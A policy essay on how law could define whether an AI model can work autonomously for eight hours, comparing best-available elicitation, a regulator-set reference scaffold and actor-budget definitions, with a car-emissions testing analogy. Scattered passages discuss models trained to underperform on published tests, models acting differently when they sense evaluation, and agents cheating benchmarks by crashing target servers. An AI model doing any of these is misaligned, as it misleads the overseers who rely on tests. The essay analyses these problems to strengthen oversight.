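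Time may be a bigger problem than access. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mainly asks testers to build their own scaffolds and rerun failed tests, and Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually can't do either in three weeks or less.

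Developers worry, with some reason, that deep access could reveal trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on site. A less demanding option is for the developer to do the elicitation and an outsider to criticise it. METR has worked in both ways. In 2026 it ran its own pre-deployment evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and in 2025 it reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss and made recommendations.

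### "Best available" has no end point

There is always another prompt to try, so two honest testers can stop at different points and disagree even if both follow METR's guidelines exactly. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs on the test set. It passes ten, fails six for real reasons, and fails four because it checked its work so carefully that it ran out of tokens. METR lets the tester choose how to handle trade-offs. One tester treats the four as spurious and counts them as successes, for a score of 70%. The other tries to fix the problem on the development set, finds that the fix doesn't carry over, and counts the four as failures, for a score of 50%. If the law requires 60%, they reach opposite conclusions.

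Counting a failed run as a success can also overstate the agent's ability. If the agent hits a bug two hours into an eight-hour task, nobody knows whether it would have finished. A law that adopted this procedure should probably require a rerun wherever possible.

METR addresses the missing end point by asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance" on the test tasks. A regulator can find out by hiring another team. If three good engineers spend a fortnight on the model and barely improve its score, the first tester did a reasonable job. This replaces much of the argument with an experiment, which is an improvement, but the regulator still has to specify how many engineers to hire, for how long and with how much money. The testers would then be working to a fixed budget for effort, and "best available" would mean the best that such a team could find.

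### Developers gain by trying less hard

METR's guidelines include some checks on a developer that would prefer a low score. A third party can read the transcripts and verify that every failed run has an acceptable explanation. Testers may not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the score, and METR treats a significantly lower score after exclusions or repeats as evidence of gaming.

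These checks work on the runs that took place, but they are much weaker against a developer that never tried a promising scaffold. METR would have evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, but a company that deliberately avoided looking for one could sign this truthfully. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and those who develop it. That should help a little, although both groups still work for a company that wants to release the model.

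Outside elicitation is a stronger remedy. METR suggests judging the declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the developer's result. A law could also penalize the developer if that team succeeds by a wide margin within a few weeks, which would give the developer a financial reason to find the better scaffold first.

### Scores from different scaffolds

Suppose six engineers tune a model's scaffold for a month and the model reaches a time horizon of nine hours, while another model reaches six hours after one person works on it for a week. These results don't show which model is more capable. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lists consistent prompting as a good practice for comparing models.

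Defenders of the best available elicitation can reply that a threshold test doesn't need to rank models. If each model is tested under the conditions in which it performs best, the regulator learns whether each one crosses the threshold, and it doesn't matter that the scores came from different scaffolds. This is a reasonable answer on safety, but it is less satisfactory as law, because a company that tested more carefully could face heavier duties than another company with an equally capable model.

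A partial fix is to also run every model in one ordinary scaffold and publish both scores. METR expects elicitation to raise performance above the baseline, so if a developer's month of tuning produced no gain, the regulator would have reason to ask what the developer did.

### Can any test show that a model is incapable?

Barnett and Thiergart's objection to upper bounds applies even to the best elicitation, but they are more optimistic about testing for misuse by people. For that, a tester only has to be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. As long as the weights don't leak, the tester can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training. Outdoing human attackers isn't enough if the worry is an AI system pursuing its own aims, because the system might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

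Further training does not fully solve this. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might stop a model from underperforming on purpose when humans can supply examples of good work, but nobody can supply examples of a skill that no human has. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises two more ordinary possibilities. A model might do better with non-human strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or training might need more examples than the testers have.

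They are right that testing can't provide certainty. But the eight-hour clause is an easier case than most, since it concerns tasks that skilled people already do and can demonstrate. A regulator that will exempt some models anyway should still prefer to rely on a model's failure after a month of serious elicitation effort than on its failure in a bare loop.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and to justify each one to outside experts. For the eight-hour test, a developer might have to declare that no scaffold likely to appear in the next six months would lift its model over the threshold, and explain why. This would quickly expose weak elicitation. But the proposal would also halt development where the justifications are inadequate.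 Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how anyone could justify an assumption of full elicitation for autonomous capabilities, so the proposal could stop frontier development altogether if applied strictly.

OpenAI's rule has a similar difficulty. If a model counts as over the threshold until someone rules this out, and no test can rule it out completely, every model counts as over the threshold. OpenAI avoids this result by relying on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A statute would need to specify a standard of proof, such as the 95% confidence in METR's example, even though that figure covers chance variation between runs but not scaffolds that nobody has tried.

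### Safety margins and re-testing

A safety margin allows for some of those untried scaffolds. If $H$ is the measured time horizon, $T$ the legal threshold and $m$ the factor by which later elicitation might raise the result, the regulator exempts a model only when

$$m \times H < T.$$

With an eight-hour threshold and $m = 2$, a model must score below four hours to be exempt.

The hard part is choosing $m$. METR has published a short research report meant to inform this choice, but says its work supports only "very approximate estimates" of performance after more elicitation. A modest margin can cover gradual improvements, but it would not have covered a jump like Project Naptime's, from 5% to 71%, and a margin large enough for that would include many weak models. Barnett and Thiergart also criticise the buffers that companies use to cover their next, larger model, because a dangerous ability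 might appear at the same time as the milder one that was supposed to give warning.

A safety margin only has to last until the next test, so more frequent testing allows a smaller one. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for reassessing a model once six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. The policy used calendar months because Anthropic had no better measure of how much those methods had improved.

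Goemans and colleagues propose an elicitation standard that is updated as gains from outside the model appear. Developers would watch agent leaderboards, GitHub and social media for new techniques, and retest released models when they found something important. They could also forecast some gains. Forecasting looks most promising for extra computing, where researchers are beginning to find regular patterns, and least promising for restricted assets such as classified data, where even the present effect is hard to estimate.

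Re-testing works best when the developer still controls the model. If a hosted model crosses the threshold a year after release, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so an open-weight model needs a much larger margin at its first test. METR's protocol similarly says that a decision to open-source a model should account for fine-tuning that others might do later.

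Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can anticipate everything their users will get a model to do, even with an updated standard. They would have testers ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This question limits how much elicitation the tester must do, which "best available" does not, but the regulator has to choose the actor, the resources and the timespan before testing can start.

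## The case for a standard configuration set by the regulator

A regulator could avoid most of these choices by publishing one test configuration and applying it to every model. If $c^*$ is this reference configuration and $S(M, c^*)$ is the success rate of model $M$ in it, the model is over the threshold when

$$S(M, c^*) \geq s,$$

where $s$ is the rate the law requires.

Under this rule, a failed test is enough to establish that a model is exempt. The law defines the threshold as a score in $c^*$, so nobody has to show what the model could do in another scaffold. This removes the problem of upper bounds only by definition, and some exempt models will still manage eight-hour tasks in better software. Supporters of a standard test accept this. Drink-driving limits involve a similar trade-off, since some drivers under the limit are unsafe, but drivers, police and courts all know what the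 limit is.

### Why a standard test suits the law

A developer can run a published test itself, before release or even halfway through training, and find out which duties it will face. It can't do that if the law requires the best available elicitation, because there is always more elicitation to try.

If a developer disputes the result of a test run in the standard configuration, a court can order a rerun and check whether the regulator followed its own procedure. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a team of engineers tried hard enough, which both sides could hire experts to argue about indefinitely. An official who wanted one company to fail would have to change the test for every company, in public.

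The case for a standard configuration depends on the regulator publishing it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had finished its framework in August without disclosing the document or the metrics. A company that did badly on a test with undisclosed metrics would have little basis for an appeal, and outsiders couldn't check whether its rivals had taken the same test.

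Even a published test is only roughly repeatable. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers at Princeton University sent to NIST, the US standards agency, points out that the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. The researchers ran each task five times. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and five attempts at each reduce that to about 2. A model close to the threshold could still pass one run of the test and fail the next, so the regulation has to specify whether a result that close counts as a pass.

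### Who uses shared configurations, and why

Researchers often run many models in one scaffold to compare the models themselves. AISI's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, makes this fairly easy. According to AISI's documentation, Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, so a tester can write a scaffold once and swap the models. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a large test of this kind, in which nine models from two developers each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times in a ReAct scaffold, for a total of 6,390 runs.

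AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that limits on tokens, time and spending keep tests "affordable and comparable". AISI compared older and newer models in the same type of scaffold, which gave it some reason to attribute differences in how well they used a large budget to the models themselves. But it told policymakers that they need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets", which is much closer to the case for the best available elicitation.

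The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, built a standard scaffold for each of its benchmarks. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the project, explains that it did so because most models are never compared on the same benchmark, in the same environment and with the same scaffold. Consistent tests also help the Frontier Model Forum's members judge new models. If a new model scores consistently below one that a developer has already judged safe enough to release, the Forum says, the developer can often infer that the new one is acceptable too.

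NIST's guidance is the nearest thing to an official text. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. (The center has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).) The Princeton comment lists the draft's principles for test design as comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. These principles conflict in much the same way as the three views on "can". Comparability favours a reference configuration, performance optimisation favours elicitation, and external validity (resemblance to real use) favours asking who the user is.

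Testing bodies from ten governments have since tried to settle part of this conflict. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends that testers always score outputs in the same way, but standardise prompts and settings only as far as the purpose of the test requires. A tester who wants to know what a model can do should use a prompt that suits that model. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although the network says many of the practices apply to them.

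None of these bodies has proposed its configuration as a legal test. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address the use of evaluations for certification, because regulators and insurers increasingly rely on the results. But NIST's August 2026 draft on evaluation would help organisations design their own tests in place of "one-size-fits-all" ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

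A scientist comparing two models only needs to test them the same way, so a weak scaffold may be adequate if it holds both back equally. A regulator with a fixed threshold also needs the scaffold to be reasonably good, because a weak one exempts models that should exceed the threshold.

### What the regulator would have to publish

The regulator would need to specify far more than "a standard ReAct scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and finds that developers had to make decisions about the same seven things in each: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, subagents and extensions. The simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single command-line tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools. A judge's technical adviser could read Mini-SWE-Agent's code in an afternoon,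 but far more people do serious work in products like Claude Code.

The table shows what a reference configuration for the eight-hour clause might contain. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Illustrative entry | Why the regulator must fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Full source code and settings of version 1.0.0 | Small changes to the loop can rescue or lose a run |
| Prompts | Every instruction, including the message the scaffold sends when the model stalls | "Please continue" may be the difference between a pass and a fail |
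| Tools | Command shell, Python, and a browser limited to listed sites | Tester A's agent got stuck on a library that B's could download |
| Compaction | Summarise at 130,000 tokens and keep the five latest files | A bad summary can ruin a long task |
| Token cap | 50 million per attempt, counting everything the model reads and writes | Two ways of counting can differ fiftyfold |
| Time cap | 48 hours, excluding outages | A slow server shouldn't earn an exemption |
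| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning effort and safeguards | Different providers may serve the same model with different context lengths |
| Attempts | Five per task, all counted | Otherwise a tester can report the best or the worst |
| Scoring | Unit tests; average success of at least 60%; listed forms of cheating count as failures | Testers disagree about what a success is |
| Updates | Every January, with six months' notice | Developers need to know which version will apply |

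Publishing the prompts without the settings would leave out a good deal of what controls the agent's behaviour. Barbaste and colleagues compared the same scaffolds in April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving rules about that behaviour from the prompts into the settings.

The entry on cheating also needs care. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the NIST center's old test transcripts for runs in which an agent had succeeded by subverting the task. In at least 4.8% of the runs on one internal cybersecurity benchmark, the agent succeeded by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the particular flaw it was supposed to. They recommend standard rules for each benchmark on what an agent may and may not do. Without such rules, testers would disagree about whether a crashed server counts as a success.

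A cap in dollars would also make the number of tokens a model can use depend on what a company decides to charge, which a token cap would at least avoid. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives prices of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the same money would let the cheaper model read 150 times as much.

### European car emissions testing

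Europe has long experience with a fixed test that companies wanted to do well on. Until 2017, new cars went through a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. Each car stood on rollers and followed the same schedule of speeds for just under 20 minutes, covering 11 km at an average of about 34 km/h and taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. Part of the schedule dated from 1970, and manufacturers knew its exact timing.

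The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, compared cars' official carbon dioxide figures with the fuel that drivers actually used. Its *From Laboratory to Road* series estimated that the gap grew from about 8% for new cars in 2001 to 39% in 2017. Much of the gap came from legal practices. A manufacturer could, for instance, start the test with a fully charged battery and leave out the heavy optional equipment that customers would order.

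The results for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, were worse. In 2014 the same group reported that 15 modern diesel cars, measured on the road, emitted on average about seven times the European limit. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesels contained software that could detect a laboratory test and turn up the emission controls during it.

A 2007 European regulation had already banned "defeat devices", which it defined broadly as any design element that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and, in response, makes the emission controls less effective in normal use. Manufacturers relied heavily on an exception for protecting the engine. Some cars ran part of their controls fully only between 15°C and 33°C, which excludes much of the year in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this was a defeat device too. The ban was well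 drafted, but the authorities mostly tested cars in the laboratory, where a defeat device is hardest to notice. The evidence that exposed Volkswagen came from researchers in West Virginia who had put measuring equipment in the cars and driven them on the road.

From September 2017, the EU phased in two replacement tests. The first is a longer and faster laboratory cycle, lasting 30 minutes and reaching 131 km/h. The second uses portable equipment on public roads, where the route, traffic and weather vary within set bounds. Regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later tightened that allowance.

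The new laboratory cycle narrowed the carbon dioxide gap but did not close it. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted roughly 20% more on the road than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because that figure was based on much more frequent charging than happens in practice.

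The fixed cycle was still useful because without it regulators would have had no common limit to enforce. But regulators also needed a second test that manufacturers couldn't rehearse, and they added one only after a scandal. They also took about a decade to develop and adopt the new laboratory cycle, and an AI regulator that took as long would now be introducing a scaffold that predates ChatGPT.

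### Developers would train to the test

A published test makes it easier for a developer to cheat in the way METR feared, by training a model to fail. The developer could teach the model to recognise the published prompts and do slightly worse on them, which would closely resemble what Volkswagen's software did.

A law could ban this in wording similar to the 2007 regulation, but enforcement would be harder because engineers can read a car's software, while nobody can reliably identify a habit by inspecting a model's weights. A model may also behave differently under test even if nobody planned it. The International Network warns that behaviour can shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that a model may notice this without mentioning it. There would probably be arguments about exceptions too. A developer could say that its model failed because it refused risky steps,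 much as car makers said they were protecting the engine.

A ban would not prevent the problem from arising without cheating, when a developer tunes a model for its own scaffold and ignores the regulator's. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. The leaderboard's team suspects that something like this tuning explains the gap.

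Keeping the tasks secret helps prevent one kind of training to the test, since a developer can't train on tasks it has never seen. NIST launched a testing programme on this principle in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes it as using blind test data, at first mainly for models that handle images as well as text. CORE-Bench's designers similarly held back a set of papers, which they planned to open once an agent passed 80%.

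Secrecy makes appeals harder, though, and the same benchmark shows why appeals matter. After the Claude Code result, the team found that it had marked correct answers as failures on eight tasks and that a ninth had become impossible. Fixing these problems raised the score from 78% to 95%. With a legal threshold at 80%, the grading errors alone would have exempted the model. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, spotted several of them, which he could hardly have done if the tasks had been secret. A workable compromise is to publish each set of tasks after a year of use and, until then, let an independent expert inspect the tasks for anyone who appeals.

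Keeping the tasks secret doesn't hide the scaffold, so the regulator also needs something like the road test. It could run released models in the scaffolds their customers use and compare the results with the official score. If a model had a time horizon of five hours in the reference configuration and fifteen in a popular product, its developer would have to explain the difference or accept the higher figure. The regulator should set the permitted gap in advance, as the EU did with its factor of 2.1.

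### A fixed scaffold gets old

Barbaste and colleagues had to substantively revise three of their April observations by July because the scaffolds had changed so much in one quarter. A reference scaffold that was adequate in January might be outdated by December. Tasks and token caps become outdated too. The Frontier Model Forum says developers replace benchmarks once they stop distinguishing between models, and AISI warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

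Compute thresholds have a similar problem even though they involve no scaffold. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed $10^{26}$ FLOP when President Biden's order adopted that figure in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will be above the threshold by 2030, although the definition was meant for a handful.

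The regulator could schedule updates, and existing laws offer models. The Center notes that Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's thresholds by delegated act, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Center wants Congress to have NIST's center write a definition based on capabilities, with a regular process for revising it.

Some changes shouldn't need a full rulemaking. The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish bug fixes from additions and from significant changes in design, and a regulator could use a different procedure for each. It might fix a broken unit test by public notice within days, but consult for several months before replacing the scaffold. At each major update, it should test a few older models on both the old and new versions. If they all gain two hours of time horizon, much of newer models'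 apparent progress comes from the scaffold, and the regulator can decide openly whether to move the threshold.

AISI has the beginnings of a method for setting the token cap. It says it is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. A regulator could set its cap at the point where more tokens stop helping the strongest current models do so, and repeat the exercise every year. That would be a much better basis than a round number, although it may be expensive.

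Even with annual updates, a new public scaffold could lift exempt models over the threshold up to a year before the next update. A regulator can shorten this gap by allowing an early update when its checks on released models show a large difference. Early updates make the test somewhat less predictable for developers, and predictability was one of the main reasons for having a fixed test.

### A shared scaffold favours some models

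Putting every model in the same scaffold biases the comparison if the scaffold suits some models better than others. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, and its team now thinks that assumption may no longer hold. In a legal test, a developer whose model works poorly with the reference scaffold would get an undeserved exemption, while a competitor whose equally capable model suits the scaffold would have to meet the legal duties.

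One remedy is to publish several reference scaffolds and count the best score:

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,k} S(M, c_j) \geq s.$$

This resembles the formula for models that people can "easily modify", but here the regulator has listed all $k$ configurations, so everyone knows what the test includes. The list might contain a minimal scaffold like Mini-SWE-Agent, a well-regarded open-source one, and the developer's own commercial product if it sells one. If that product had been on the list, Opus 4.5's 78% would have counted. A developer also couldn't lower its score by submitting a bad scaffold, because the test would still include the others.

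Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% in each of three scaffolds, and the pass mark is 60% on 50 tasks with one attempt at each. The model has about a 10% chance of reaching the mark by luck in any given scaffold, but about a 27% chance of reaching it in at least one of the three if the results are independent. The regulator can avoid most of this inflation by using one batch of tasks to find the model's best scaffold and a fresh batch to measure the score.

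Each extra scaffold also raises the cost of testing, and Hugging Face found that small scaffold choices can increase the cost of a benchmark tenfold. Three or four scaffolds seem about right to start with. A test with a longer list would miss fewer capable models and come closer to a search for the model's best performance, but a developer could still run everything on the list before release and know the result.

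## The case for defining capability by who is using the model and what they can spend

Testers A and B would have much less to argue about if the eight-hour clause named the person using the model. On the third view, a model has a capability if an actor could get the model to show it while spending less than a set budget. The actor has unrestricted access to the model and may combine it with other software. The law has to name the actor and set the budget.

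A test that assumes unrestricted access to a model counts the capabilities that its filters block. If a company blocks its model from writing malicious code, but anyone with the weights could cheaply remove the block, the model can still write malicious code. Lawmakers can relax this assumption for actors who will never have the weights, such as ordinary customers.

Let $K_a$ be the configurations that actor $a$ has the skill, access and time to build, $x_a$ the actor's budget and $s_a$ the success rate the law requires. The model is over the threshold for that actor when

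$$\max_{c \in K_a,\ \mathrm{cost}(c) \le x_a} S(M, c) \geq s_a.$$

Defining capability by who is using the model and what they can spend has the same form as the rule for models that people can "easily modify", although that rule didn't specify whose abilities decide what is easy. The definition also makes it easier to show that a model was wrongly exempted. If the clause describes a firm with $50,000, any firm with $50,000 can try to get the model to meet the legal threshold, and the regulator could pay a bounty to the first that succeeds.

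### Turning a spending curve into a number

Agents usually succeed more often when they can spend more, though the gain varies widely by task. McFadyen and colleagues argue that testers need results at both high and low budgets, to learn what well-resourced actors and people with little money could each do. Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, similarly proposes replacing single benchmark scores with curves that plot performance against compute, and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to cover realistic heavy spending.

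A threshold still needs a number. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham sets out several ways to get one. He writes $s_A(x)$ for the agent's score after spending $x$, and $s_H(x)$ for a person's. Spending can mean money, tokens or time, but comparing agents with people requires a common unit. These are four of his measures:

| Measure | Formula | Where it breaks down |
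|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | $s_A(\bar{x})$ | Defined at any budget the tester can afford, but too low a figure if the agent is still improving there |
| Score at the plateau | $s_A(x_p)$, where $x_p$ is the spending at which the curve's slope falls below a chosen value | Undefined if the curve never flattens |
| Spending for a fixed score | $\inf\{x : s_A(x) \geq \bar{s}\}$ | No finite value if the agent never reaches $\bar{s}$ |
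| Expenditure horizon | $\sup\{x \geq 0 : s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)\}$ | No finite value if the agent matches or beats people at every budget; unstable if the two curves have similar slopes |

A hypothetical agent attempting eight-hour tasks succeeds 10% of the time when it can spend $10 a task, 30% at $100, 50% at $1,000 and 55% at $10,000. Skilled people paid the same sums succeed 0%, 5%, 45% and 95% of the time. The agent's score at a fixed budget of $100 is 30%. Its plateau score is 50% if the regulator calls the curve flat once ten times the money adds fewer than ten points. Reaching 50% costs $1,000, and the cost of reaching 60% is unknown. The expenditure horizon, the highest budget at which the agent still matches people, is somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. A law that applied to agents with a success rate of at least 40% would exempt this agent if it used the score at $100 and cover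 it if it used the plateau score.

METR (2026) estimated expenditure horizons on a real task, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It put the human cost of a 1% improvement at about $2,500, based partly on interviews with two leading contributors. It then let agents spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 matched people up to spending of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300.

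Those figures depend heavily on the estimate of what the same improvement would cost people. If a 1% improvement costs them $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. On the lowest estimate, GPT-5.5 comes out ahead. A developer near a legal threshold would therefore have a strong incentive to argue for an estimate that favors it.

The expenditure horizon also stops working once an agent beats people at every budget, which is about when a regulator would most want a measurement. For that case, Cunningham suggests dividing what a person would cost to reach a fixed score by what the agent costs to reach the same score.

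### Cost per success

Cunningham also covers a measure from Erol and colleagues (2025), who divide the cost of one attempt, $C$, by its chance of success, $R$:

$$v = \frac{C}{R}.$$

This is the expected cost of one correct result if somebody keeps retrying and the attempts are independent. It has no finite value if the agent never succeeds.

The hypothetical agent costs $100 per success when each attempt costs $10, about $333 when each costs $100, and $2,000 when each costs $1,000. A person would cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. So the cheapest plan appears to be many $10 attempts, each with a low chance of success.

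But someone has to work out which attempt succeeded. If an engineer on the same wage needs 20 minutes to check each one, every attempt costs another $50. The three figures become $600, $500 and $2,100, which makes the $100 attempts the best value. If checking is free, for example because unit tests already exist, the original figures don't change.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to a benchmark average can be misleading. An agent that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest also has a 10% success rate. At $10 an attempt, its pooled cost per success is $100, but no number of retries would solve the other nine tasks.

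### The eight-hour clause for three actors

For an ordinary customer, the clause might read:

> A model can act autonomously if it succeeds without help at least nine times in ten on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, when a customer uses the product as sold on a plan costing up to $100 a month.

The required success rate is high because a customer who can't write software probably can't check it either. The budget is realistic. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists two Claude plans at $20 and $100 a month in April 2026. The invented agent would be exempt because it succeeds only 55% of the time, even at $10,000 a task.

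A small firm can retry and check, so its clause can use cost per success:

> A model can act autonomously if a firm with two software engineers and $50,000 can get it to complete such tasks for less than $1,200 per success, including the cost of checking. The firm may use any access the developer sells and any public scaffold.

At $500 per success, the invented agent meets this threshold, provided its successes aren't all on the same few tasks. The $1,200 is what the firm would pay a person, so this version tests whether the model is worth using instead of a person.

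A well-funded state may need only one success, and it may have stolen the weights:

> A model can act autonomously if a team of fifty specialists with the model's weights, $10 million and a year could get it to complete most such tasks at least once.

The agent also meets this threshold before the specialists do any work, because an average success rate of 55% means it can solve at least 55% of the tasks. A statute that used all three clauses would have to attach duties to each separately.

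Zhang defines an actor by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang's examples include a radicalised graduate researcher with less than $1,000, a university laboratory and up to six months, and a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million who want results within a week. Under a law that specified only the budget, the criminals would always count as the more capable actor, even though the researcher has far longer to learn how to use the model.

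### Testing a product as sold

The clause about customers is the easiest to test. The tester buys a subscription, runs the tasks on the product and counts the correct results. The developer has already chosen the scaffold, tools and safeguards, so there is no dispute about whether the tester tried hard enough to improve them.

A subscription rarely buys a stated number of tokens, however, so the inference budget depends on usage limits that the developer controls. The developer could tighten those limits for a month, pass the test and loosen them again. The product may also change between the test and the appeal. A regulator could deal with much of this by buying ordinary accounts without identifying itself, spreading the runs over several weeks, and testing again whenever the developer raises the limits.

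Refusals are harder to deal with. METR's elicitation guidelines treat an ethical refusal as a fixable failure, whereas a product test counts it as a failure because the customer didn't get the work. That seems right for a customer who asks once and gives up, but many customers will rephrase the request, so the clause should say how many times the tester may rephrase it.

A product test also can't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. If a developer publishes the weights without a product, the customer's clause doesn't apply, and the regulator has to use one of the other two clauses.

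### Choosing the actor is a political decision

Companies already refer to actors in their safety policies, mostly in terms too vague to test. Zhang collected the descriptions from twelve developers' policies. Magic's was the most specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Google DeepMind wrote of "well-resourced state actors" without saying what resources they had. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credited one company with tying its elicitation effort to threat actors' resources, but noted that the company could say more about what it assumed those resources were.

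Even modest-sounding labels can cover very different budgets. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines a "novice" as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Zhang's lowest funding level ends at $1,000. In a RAND report on protecting model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort attackers into five classes. According to Zhang, the second class is a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, so RAND's skilled attacker could have a third of the novice's money.

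A legislature can't settle the budget by looking at past attacks either, because their costs vary too widely. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about $69 million. A budget based on the usual attack would be more than a thousand times smaller than one based on the sarin programme, and test results can't determine which of the two a legislature should choose.

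Supporters of the third view can answer that somebody makes this choice anyway. A tester who stops after a million tokens has assumed an attacker with little money, usually without writing it down. Zhang argues that organisations can share a way of describing actors without agreeing on which ones to fear, and that sharing it at least makes their disagreements visible. That's a good answer, and it is better to have this argument in a legislature than to let a tester's budget settle it. But legislators will also hear from developers who want the test to assume an actor with little money.

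### A fixed sum buys more each year

Suppose, for illustration, that the price of tokens halves every year. If a million tokens cost $5 this year, as in the earlier example, $100 buys 20 million tokens this year and 40 million next year. Tester B's agent needed 30 million to find its solution, so the same model would be exempt this year and over the threshold next year, even though no one had changed it.

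One reply is to index the budget. If $x_0$ is the original budget and $P_t$ the price of computing in year $t$, the budget becomes

$$x_t = x_0 \times \frac{P_t}{P_0}.$$

Next year's budget would then be $50, which still buys 20 million tokens, and the model would stay exempt.

The budget's index has to track the price of computing, such as the rent on a standard chip, and not the price of completing a given task. If better models cut the cost of an eight-hour task by 90% and the budget fell by 90% too, the improvement would not show up in the test.

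Even a sound index measures something slightly different from what customers can do, because they still have $100 next year and can buy twice as much with it. Indexing makes sense for comparing models over time, and it gives developers some stability. But for a threshold based on what people can do, it seems better to adjust the budget only for ordinary inflation, retest every year and accept that some old models will cross the threshold.

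### Measuring the expensive end of the curve

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs are already squeezing the researchers who evaluate frontier models. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Brown's estimate that measuring what a model can do with $1 million of computing might cost billions of dollars per release. For example, running each of 200 problems 24 times at $1 million a run would cost $4.8 billion.

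One long run can yield a score at each level of spending, so a tester doesn't have to pay separately for every point on the curve. Cunningham warns that these scores match those from separate runs only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much it expects to spend. An agent told it has $10,000 may spend the first $1,000 exploring, and would then score lower at $1,000 than one that planned for that sum.

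The other reply is that a tester could run the model at low budgets, fit a line to its scores against the logarithm of spending, and extend the line to forecast the score at the actor's budget. The invented agent scores 10% at $10 and 30% at $100, so the line predicts 50% at $1,000, which is correct, and 70% at $10,000, where the agent actually scores 55%.

Real agents seem to fall short in a similar way. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving as the budget grew, but a tenfold increase in tokens improved performance less at the largest budgets than at smaller ones. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance flattens past some number of tokens in every release period studied. McFadyen and colleagues, however, found that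 performance was still rising at the largest budgets they tested.

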